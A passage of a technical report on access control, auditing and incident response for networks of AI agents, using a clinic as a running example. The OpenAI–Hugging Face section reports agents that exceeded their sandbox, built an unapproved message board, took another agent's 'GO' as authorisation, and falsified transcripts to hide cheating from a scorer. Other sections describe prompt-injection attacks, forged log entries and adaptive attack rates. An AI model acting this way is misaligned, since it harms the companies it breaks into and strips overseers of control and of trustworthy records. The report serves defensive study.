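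The table shows that RECONS protects about as well as blanket redaction and destroys much less legitimate information. It is weaker evidence that checking each recipient helps, because a fixed list that ignored the recipient let every authorised disclosure through and leaked only 0.56 points more. In an earlier test, however, the fixed list passed 50 of 2,092 values to agents that had no right to them, while the recipient check passed none.

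Most of the remaining leakage came from the first step, where the detector missed 95.5% of the values that got through. Later steps can act only on values the detector has found. Leakage was 17.6% for names and addresses, 23.3% for items with a set format such as account numbers, and 55.7% for facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses. The clinic most needs to protect diagnoses, which already have their own field in the chart database. Labelling the diagnosis when the records agent reads that field would be more reliable than searching for it in later messages.

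### Enforcing the rules in the network

A company that uses agents from several suppliers may be unable to add labels or filters inside each one. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the checks between the agents instead. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that handles everything the agent sends to other agents, tools or outside services. The sidecar can allow a message, remove part of it, block it or ask a person. A central system, which the agents cannot reach, sends the rules to all the sidecars.

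By default, an agent could not send a user's data anywhere. For each task, the central system would issue a permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. This permission resembles Hardy's capability, but it covers passing information on as well as opening a file. In the clinic, one permission might let the front-desk agent send the laboratory a patient number and the name of a test to order a blood test. The front-desk agent's sidecar would then block it from sending the laboratory a diagnosis, even if the laboratory's agent asked for one.

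Fixed rules would handle clear cases like this, and a language model in the sidecar would judge those that depend on context. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might mislead that model through the context an agent supplies. The sidecars also can no longer track data once it leaves the company, and the design does not yet deal well with agents that create new subagents as they work. Two agents running inside one program could exchange text without it passing through a sidecar.

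The paper presents a design but no test results. Separating the rules from the agents is still useful, because the clinic could replace the front-desk agent's model without having to trust the new model to enforce the rules.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Loss of usefulness | Labelling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No direct transfer breaks a rule, if the labels are right | Task completion fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o | Labels for the data from every tool |
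| FLOWSEAL | A program intercepts every outgoing call, but a model judges some of the content | Small on ordinary tasks, large when sharing was right | Each sensitive record, its owner and permitted recipients |
| RECONS | Nothing for values the detector misses | 5.9% of authorised disclosures | Which agents may have which fields |
| Sidecars | Fixed rules apply to every message that passes through a sidecar | Not measured | Rules and data labels for the whole network |

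The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Of the methods with test results, FIDES offers the strongest guarantee. It suits the clinic better than the average suggests, because rescheduling a check-up rarely requires an agent to follow instructions in a document. A research team whose agents read unfamiliar websites all day would lose much more by using it.

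The clinic can also keep the labelling manageable by starting with a few fields, such as diagnoses, medication and psychiatric notes. APPA supports introducing labels gradually, with some tools labelled before others. A detector like the one in RECONS could then check free text before it reaches the messaging agent, as a second layer for anything without a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using labels in addition to least privilege, not instead of it.

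### Paraphrase, inference and combined answers

Paraphrase mainly defeats methods that examine wording. Inherited labels stay attached to paraphrased data as long as it remains inside the system. But if Sam reads Ana's diagnosis on a screen and types it into a new request, the software receives it only as a message from Sam. FIDES treats users' messages as trusted and public unless the organisation sets another label, so the diagnosis would lose its protection.

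An agent's actions can also reveal a secret that it never writes down. If the front-desk agent books 40-minute appointments only for patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, a receptionist can infer the diagnosis from the calendar. FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no action that others can see. The clinic could avoid this leak by also giving long appointments for several unrelated reasons.

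*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system designed to trace such indirect flows. NeuroTaint detected 37 of 40 cases in which data had influenced an agent's choices, compared with 17 for FIDES, and 28 of 30 flows between agents or sessions, compared with 5. It raised one false alarm in 140 cases where no data had moved, while FIDES raised 94. But it raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where several sources covered similar topics. Since a clinic's messages often cover similar topics, NeuroTaint would be more useful for alerting staff than for blocking messages automatically.

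Several harmless answers can also reveal a secret when someone puts them together. One agent might tell the laboratory that Ana has a blood test every three months, another that the test measures lithium, and a third that the results go to a psychiatrist. None of them has stated her diagnosis, but the laboratory could guess it.

Evidence is mixed on how often information held by separate agents can be combined to reveal a protected value. Ogundoyin and Ikram studied information left over from ordinary work. They examined 172,949 pairs of agents' views and found no case in which two agents could together work out a protected value that neither had alone. They also cite research by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary gathered harmless answers from several agents to reconstruct a secret. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31–39% of those attempts.

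Fixed-format answers can still reveal too much, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. An agent that could ask unlimited questions about Ana could work through a list of diagnoses, so the clinic should limit which questions each agent may ask about a patient and how many. It also has to count questions across tasks, since the laboratory might ask one in March and another in June. GAAP, another system that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes, keeps a history of disclosures from one task to the next. A program could use such a history to check what the laboratory has already been told about Ana before releasing another answer.

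## Recording and auditing access between agents

The clinic needs a record of every exchange between its agents before it can check what it has already told the laboratory about Ana. A reviewer would use the same record to find out how someone obtained information they had no right to. For each piece of data, the reviewer has to establish which agent obtained it, for whom and under which permission, what prompted the request, and where the data went next.

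In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the agents followed the rules and whether anyone can trust the record. They point out that checking a record against a rule has three possible results: the agents complied, they broke the rule, or nobody can tell because the record lacks a field the rule depends on. If the clinic requires staff to approve every release of psychiatric notes but its log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has.

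### One entry for one request

Suppose Ana has approved moving her check-up, and the front-desk agent asks the records agent whether she needs a blood test first. The clinic's software could write this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12:07 |
| Task, step and earlier step | Task 4471, step 3, follows step 2 |
| Agent that asked | Front-desk agent, identified by its certificate |
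| Agent that answered | Records agent |
| Acting for | Ana, who approved the task in the patient portal at 09:10 |
| Permission | One question about Ana's blood test, valid until 09:14 |
| Prompted by | Ana's email, number 8812 |
| Data obtained | The blood-test field of Ana's chart |
| Outcome | Answered |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a similar entry for requests between A2A agents. It records the two agents, the permissions, the outcome and the numbers that link one step to the next. It has no field for the user, the text that prompted the request or the data returned, so the clinic would have to add those.

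The entry can't show where the answer goes next because the front-desk agent hasn't used it yet. When that agent writes to Ana, the software creates a new entry that lists step 3 as its earlier step. A reviewer can then follow the answer forward from the chart to the message, or backward from the message to Ana's email.

Logs should record refused requests as well as approved ones. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that was sent, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around a rule.

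### What a partial log leaves out

Suppose the front-desk agent follows the instructions hidden in the letter supposedly from Ana's insurer. It obtains her psychiatric notes and has the messaging agent send them to an address in the letter. It then moves the appointment as usual.

| What the clinic logs | What a reviewer finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers to patients | "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10" | Nothing went wrong |
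| The user's name for each chart opened | Ana's notes, opened for Ana | A patient looked at her own notes |
| Every step, with its source and recipient | The front-desk agent read the letter, asked for the notes and had them sent outside | Someone used the letter to get the notes |

In 41.7% of AgentLeak's runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean, so a log of final answers would have missed those leaks. A log of users' names can also implicate an innocent person. In Costello's first test at ServiceNow, it would have named the administrator, who had only run a summarising agent.

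### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents themselves were the unauthorised parties, since no outsider had planted instructions for them or taken control of them.

OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with each other.

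OpenAI had given all the agents a shared credential for an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. In May, agents began using the credential to leave notes for each other in the store, which they could do without exploiting a flaw. The notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had never approved.

The table combines the timeline in that account with the one in OpenAI's longer technical report.

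| Date in 2026 | What the agents did or reached | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | No alert reported |
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw internet access that OpenAI did not allow |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test that was using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
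| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet again and shared 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found online | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories | No alert reported |
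| 13–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July about unusual activity involving credentials. On 20 July, staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI asked two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could redact non-public information.

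The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the expected answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

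The agents also treated messages from each other as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. An audit record has to show where each permission came from, because an agent with no authority to approve anything can still write a message that looks like approval.

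OpenAI had signs of the problem well before the attack. Staff saw the board in late May, and responders described it correctly on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A more complete log would not have fixed this, since staff had already seen the activity and let the test run.

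The connection became clear from the records of two companies. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked it whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package store.

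Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target program. Without the prompt's wording, outsiders can't fully check what OpenAI had told the agents they could do.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the agents. One safeguard is a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI did not use this model in these tests, but the model flagged most of the dangerous actions when the company later applied it to records of the incident. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents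 broke into Hugging Face.

This is plausible, but OpenAI worked it out afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the company's claims. The estimate of more than a day is for the monitoring OpenAI had in August, not what it had when the attack began. The events of 27 June also show that an alert may not be enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

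### Records under the wrong name

When many agents share a credential, a log entry made with it shows only that one of them acted. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research work on 5 and 6 July. Giving each agent its own credential solves most of this problem, provided the logging software takes the agent's name from the credential.

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested what happens when the name comes from the message instead. They had built Connexin, a clinical research system that runs each agent in isolation and sends its messages through a relay. The relay enforces rules about who may write to whom and keeps the log. Connexin had passed all its own tests.

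The researchers then ran a script that simulated a captured agent, trying each attack 100 times. The system blocked every attempt to contact another agent directly or to break the rules on who may write to whom. But the relay accepted whatever sender's name a message contained. All 100 forged messages got through, and the log recorded each one under the innocent agent's name, so anyone who investigated would have blamed the wrong agent, and perhaps its model and instructions as well. The log did not record when the captured agent read another agent's mailbox.

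Alzahrani and Alaskar gave each agent its own credential and made a few other changes, which together took about 80 lines of code in the relay. The new version blocked all 1,200 attempts and logged refused requests under the credential actually used to make them. It added about 0.23 milliseconds per message. The test used only two agents, made-up messages and no language model, so it shows what a captured agent could do but not how often a real one would try.

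### False and incomplete records

A log with the right names is of little use if someone can change it later. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if the text changes even slightly. The software calculates h₁ = H(r₁) for the first log entry, r₁, and hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁) for each later entry, rₙ. If someone alters the third entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. An intruder who controls the software could recalculate the whole chain, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

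Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection at four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that wrote the log. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing a chained record whenever an agent's software moves information from one of its stores to another. At the clinic, this would help a reviewer find out how a false note got into the shared memory.

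A hash chain shows only that an entry has stayed the same since the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the program that runs an agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

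Records can be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. It rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the finished record looks complete.

Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote, identified 37% of the altered copies.

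Comparing two records worked much better. The researchers kept a second record outside the program that runs the agent. It covered the traffic between that program and the model, and the processes the program started. The program omitted anything that appears only in the second record and fabricated anything that appears only in the agent's record. In one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The agents were doing programming tasks, so results could differ in a network that handles patients' requests.

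The clinic already has a second record if its chart database keeps its own log. If that log shows 31 charts opened in a morning and the records agent's log shows 30, someone should look for the missing one. The agents must not be able to write to the database's log.

Agents may have their own reasons to alter a record. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries, which the agents had made while testing ways to hide their cheating from the scorer. The false entries they found were all small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including some of the company's security credentials for monitoring sensors. A second record protects the clinic only if an agent that breaks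 into one system can't use what it finds there to reach the other.

### Finding the entries that matter

Wijk and colleagues received far more data than three people could read, and they had a total of six days at OpenAI. The copy of the message board's storage area held about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

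The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice any deliberate deception but are not confident they would have caught it. They could not have covered the material in the time they had without AI help, so a company that faces a similar incident should expect its first account to contain mistakes.

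Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that even with a complete record, reviewers must still work out which events matter. Their system builds a graph that links an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks behind them. A similar graph for access would link a patient's chart to everyone who received information from it. The clinic could build this graph from the step numbers in its entries.

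The clinic can also have a program pick out entries for a person to read, such as those that record a refused request, a message to a new address, or a chart opened for a patient who has no appointment. If the clinic's agents handle 200 requests a day and each request produces five entries, there would be 1,000 entries a day, and far fewer would be of these kinds.

Searching the text of the log entries is less reliable because agents reword what they pass on. If the software also records each message's labels, a reviewer can still find reworded data, though the results will include some messages that the data never influenced.

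### Other organisations and unapproved channels

The clinic's log doesn't record what happens inside the laboratory's systems. Software developers have long dealt with this problem by giving each request a trace number that every system passes on. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that carries this number and identifies the step that made the call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the records. If the laboratory's agents log the trace number that came with a blood-test order, the two organisations can match their entries.

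A trace number alone proves nothing, because any program can copy one. The clinic should also get the laboratory to agree to keep its entries for a set time and produce them on request. A signed receipt listing the data the laboratory received would be stronger evidence. Organisations could instead write to one shared log, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves secure coordination among many writers to future research.

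Traces cover only the channels developers know about. A log of approved messages between OpenAI's agents would have been empty, because OpenAI had not approved any. Even the copy of the message board is incomplete. OpenAI estimates that it holds at least 95% of the unapproved messages sent through the package store, but some agents also exchanged files on outside services.

An organisation can find some of these channels by logging what agents write to any resource they share. OpenAI's agents needed the store only to get software, so an alert about other files they wrote there could have exposed the first notes in May. At the clinic, one agent could pass messages to another through appointment notes in the shared calendar. The clinic could limit those notes to a few fixed phrases and flag anything else.

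### Sensitive data in the log

A log of every message includes every diagnosis the agents discussed. In Alzahrani and Alaskar's original system, the compromised agent read the whole log in all 100 attempts. Agents that write log entries should not be able to read them, and only a few staff should have access.

The clinic can reduce the risk by keeping the text of messages in a separate store with stricter access, and putting only a fingerprint of each message in the main log. The software should mix a secret key into the fingerprint calculation. Otherwise, anyone could identify a short answer by calculating the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches. Keeping the text separate also lets the clinic delete a message when privacy law requires it, without breaking the hash chain. A reviewer could then still see that one agent had sent a message to another, but not what it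 contained.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and step

A good record shows which agent opened a chart. Finding the first mistake takes more judgement, because later agents repeat it and build on it. When the insurer's letter gets the notes released, the messaging agent sends them, but the problem starts earlier, when the front-desk agent reads the letter.

Researchers have tested whether language models can read records of agents that failed at ordinary tasks and name the agent and step responsible. In the first tests on a benchmark called Who&When, the best of three methods named the right step in only 14.2% of cases, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

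*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the contents of the record matter. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete records, including everything each agent received. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When.

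| Benchmark | What the model had to work with | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | The full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When | Records of about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When | Records of about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

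On TraceElephant, logging what agents received as well as what they wrote raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure by more than three quarters. This strongly supports including the "prompted by" field in the clinic's entry. These figures come from tests in which the model was also given the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

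The ranges for Who&When cover the five models. On the longer records, Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent and Claude Opus 4.8 at naming the step. The scores are consistent with a test on only 28 of the longer records, in which case a difference of one record would separate two models by almost 4 percentage points.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the step that caused a failure. The method starts where the failure became visible and follows the information backward, narrowing the record to at most four candidate steps. A model then judges for each candidate whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. This helps to separate the original error from later steps that only passed it on. In identifying the step, the method improved on the best earlier results by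 3.45 points on the longer records and 4.40 on the shorter ones.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which agent is to blame. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, if one agent makes a mistake that another is supposed to catch, the second is at fault. Experts who labelled the failures independently did not always agree.

A clinic investigating a leak knows which data got out and who had access to it, so it starts with better information than these models had. But the tests do not measure how well a model finds the text that misled an agent. Until someone measures that, staff should treat a model's answer as a lead and check it against the entries before they blame an agent or the person who runs it.

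### How many organisations can audit their agents

Many organisations overestimate their visibility into their AI systems. In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described by Zorz, 84% said they had visibility into how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Three in four respondents had experienced a security issue or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had accessed data it should not have. The expert comment in Zorz's account comes from a vice-president of Illumio, which has an interest in the results because it sells products that limit what systems can reach. The 49% figure reflects what respondents believed about their own organisations. Few are likely to have checked their agents' logs against a second record, so the true share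 may be lower.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems worked. The Act also requires providers of these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

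These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. An agent network that only moves appointments may not count as high-risk.

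An organisation could comply with logging requirements and still be unable to investigate a leak between agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, miss failures in how people and AI systems divide roles, delegate work and supervise it. Alzahrani and Alaskar add that such requirements assume the log is true. Their forged entries show that a system has to be designed to guarantee this.

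Six months may also be too short for a network with a shared memory. If a stranger's email leads the front-desk agent to save a false note in January and the scheduling agent first uses that note in September, the clinic may already have deleted the entry that shows where it came from. The clinic should keep that entry for as long as the note stays in memory.

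## Testing the protections and withdrawing access after a breach

The clinic can save a harmless false note in a test copy of the network and ask a reviewer to trace it, to check whether the log would lead from a false note back to the email that caused it. It can test its other protections in the same copy, using invented patients and addresses it controls.

### What to test in the whole network

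The clinic has to test all four agents together, because Naik and colleagues found that single-agent results predict a network's safety poorly. The testers should also decide what counts as a failure before they start.

| Test | Example | The network fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden reads | A stranger's email requests another patient's chart | The chart database returns anything from that chart |
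| Forbidden onward disclosure | The records agent reads an invented diagnosis while answering a permitted question | The diagnosis reaches any agent, person or store that has no right to it |
| Altered decisions | A letter contains an instruction to send all referrals to one specialist | A later patient's referral changes |
| Complete audit trail | A reviewer receives only the log of the other tests | The reviewer can't establish who obtained what, for whom and why |
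| Normal tasks | Patients move appointments, with and without hostile text in the system | Too few requests end correctly |

Without the last test, a network that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

Agents should be tested while doing their ordinary work, because a model that recognises an attack when asked about it may still follow the attacker's instructions during a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested 15 models on web pages containing injected instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked separately.

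### Unit 42's test of Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a cloud service in which a supervisor agent can pass work to specialist agents. In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Unit 42 tested a sample application from Amazon in its own accounts. The application had a supervisor and three specialists, which forecast energy use, gave advice on solar panels and reduced peak demand.

The attacker was a legitimate user who could only type into the chat window. All the agents ran on the same Amazon model with their default instructions, and Bedrock's built-in protections were off. Under these conditions, Unit 42 learned what each specialist did and obtained paraphrases of the agents' instructions and details of their tools. It also got the solar panel agent to create a support ticket for a fraudulent refund.

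Two protections built into Bedrock stopped Unit 42's attacks: a pre-processing step that checks and classifies a request before the agents work on it, and a guardrail that screens text for prompt attacks. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, so a company that uses it should first check that it has turned on both protections.

Unit 42 does not give success rates or describe any attempt to adapt its attacks to the guardrail, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the guardrail would stop an attacker who keeps trying. Unit 42 also recommends that tools check their own inputs. If the ticket tool had required staff to approve refunds, the company would have had some protection even when the guardrail missed an attack.

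### What a success rate means in practice

Suppose an attack like the one in OMNI-LEAK succeeds in 1 of every 500 requests that expose an agent to the planted text. If 100 staff each make one such request a day, they make 500 in five days, and the expected number of successful attacks is one. Naik and colleagues use this calculation to warn that a company of this size could lose data within five days.

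One expected success does not make a success certain. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It passes 50% during the fourth day and 95% during the fifteenth.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success, that the results are independent, and that nobody finds and removes the planted text. If only one request in ten reached the text, the expected wait for the first success would be 50 days.

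An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed sometimes in use. If it fails in all 300 independent trials, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%. At that rate, the same company could expect one success every day. To rule out a rate of 1 in 500 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 1,500 trials without a success.

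Those trials must also represent the attacks the network will face, so repeating one text 1,500 times would not be enough.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who revises injected instructions after each failure can succeed far more often than one who uses fixed text. Chen and colleagues tested injected instructions, most of them found on real websites, on seven browser agents, with 1,024 tasks for each agent. The original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When a program revised each failed instruction in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks.

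Each of those agents worked alone, and the attacker received detailed feedback after every attempt. A stranger who emails the clinic would learn much less from a failed attempt. But someone who can build a similar network can practise on it first.

Test results depend on the attacker's ability as well as the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios with the protections outside the model switched off. Against less capable attacking models, it resisted at least 97% of attacks within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the figure fell to 87%, and to 66% when the limit rose to 320. A test report should therefore name the attacking model and the number of attempts, and the clinic should repeat the test when stronger models come out.

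Protections enforced by ordinary code have worked better than those that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A filter may be less effective at protecting a diagnosis, because an agent can reword it.

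*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, the system that limits an agent to a list of permitted tool calls. Standard attacks succeeded in 4.2% of cases and adapted ones in 2.6%. The result is encouraging, but the adapted attacks all followed one handwritten template, so a persistent attacker might find a more effective attack.

The clinic can also run a test that does not depend on an attacker's skill, by replacing the front-desk agent with a simple script that sends the records agent every kind of request the front-desk agent's credentials allow. If the script gets anything beyond the permitted answer about a blood test, the limit has failed. A pass means the limit holds for those requests even if an attacker takes over the front-desk agent's model completely.

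### Stop the affected agents

If an alert shows a real breach, the clinic first has to stop the agents involved, including any that have already read the hostile text or its results. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in 42 runs in which one agent produced faulty output.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further harmful action | Healthy work kept (median) |
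|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, stopping every agent the output reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking only the dangerous actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Airlock records what each agent reads, so it can trace faulty output from one agent to the next. In the tests, scripted programs replaced language models, and the researchers identified the faulty output for Airlock. When they spread a larger network over 63 sites, the records reached Airlock's central controller too late, and 21 of 22 runs had further harmful actions.

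The clinic has only four agents, so it should stop them all and have staff answer patients by phone. A company that runs hundreds of agents has more reason to invest in a way to stop only some of them, but it still needs a way to stop them all.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in each, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported a run as cancelled. Five of them can pause for a person's approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

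Khan used small test programs built to expose these faults. The faults rarely arose in more natural customer-service tasks, where models tended to make changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that checks every action before allowing it. This program blocked all the faults in the tests, provided that no action could bypass it. The clinic could do the same by having its mail server and databases refuse the agents' requests during an incident.

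*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what should happen after a stop. No tool call or model request should start, any open request for approval should close, and helper agents should stop too. The clinic also has to prevent new agents from starting, because newly started agents set up the second message board at OpenAI.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe what can continue after each of the usual steps:

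| Step | What it achieves | What may still continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The agent's software has accepted the request to stop | Helper agents, queued messages and prepared actions |
| End the program | That program is no longer running | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs |
| Revoke a token | Services that check with the issuer reject that token | Other tokens obtained with it, and work that a service has already accepted |

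For example, if the messaging agent has scheduled a text for tomorrow morning, the phone company may send it even though the agent has stopped. Staff therefore also have to clear the queues.

### Revoke the credentials and everything derived from them

Revoking access can take much longer than the provider indicates. In ten trials reported in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted a key and kept sending requests until Google's servers stopped accepting it. This took about 8 to 23 minutes, even though Google stated in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so the delay may now be shorter.

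Google Cloud's instructions for compromised credentials describe another delay. A program that uses a service account (an account for software rather than a person) receives short-lived tokens. Deleting the account's key does not cancel tokens the program already has, and nobody can revoke those tokens individually.

| Google credential | How long access can last |
|---|---|
| Service account key, after deletion | About 5 seconds |
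| Newer type of Gemini key, after deletion | About 1 minute |
| Standard API key, after deletion | About 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 |
| Token already issued to a service account | Up to 60 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the organisation has extended it |

Someone who deletes a service account key and sees it fail five seconds later could therefore believe the incident is over while an intruder can still use existing tokens for most of an hour. Google Cloud recommends blocking these tokens by disabling the account or adding a rule that denies it access.

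*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of unauthorised calls an intruder can make as v × t, where v is the number of calls per second and t is the number of seconds the intruder's token remains valid. At two calls a second, a 60-minute token allows 7,200 calls and a two-minute token allows 240.

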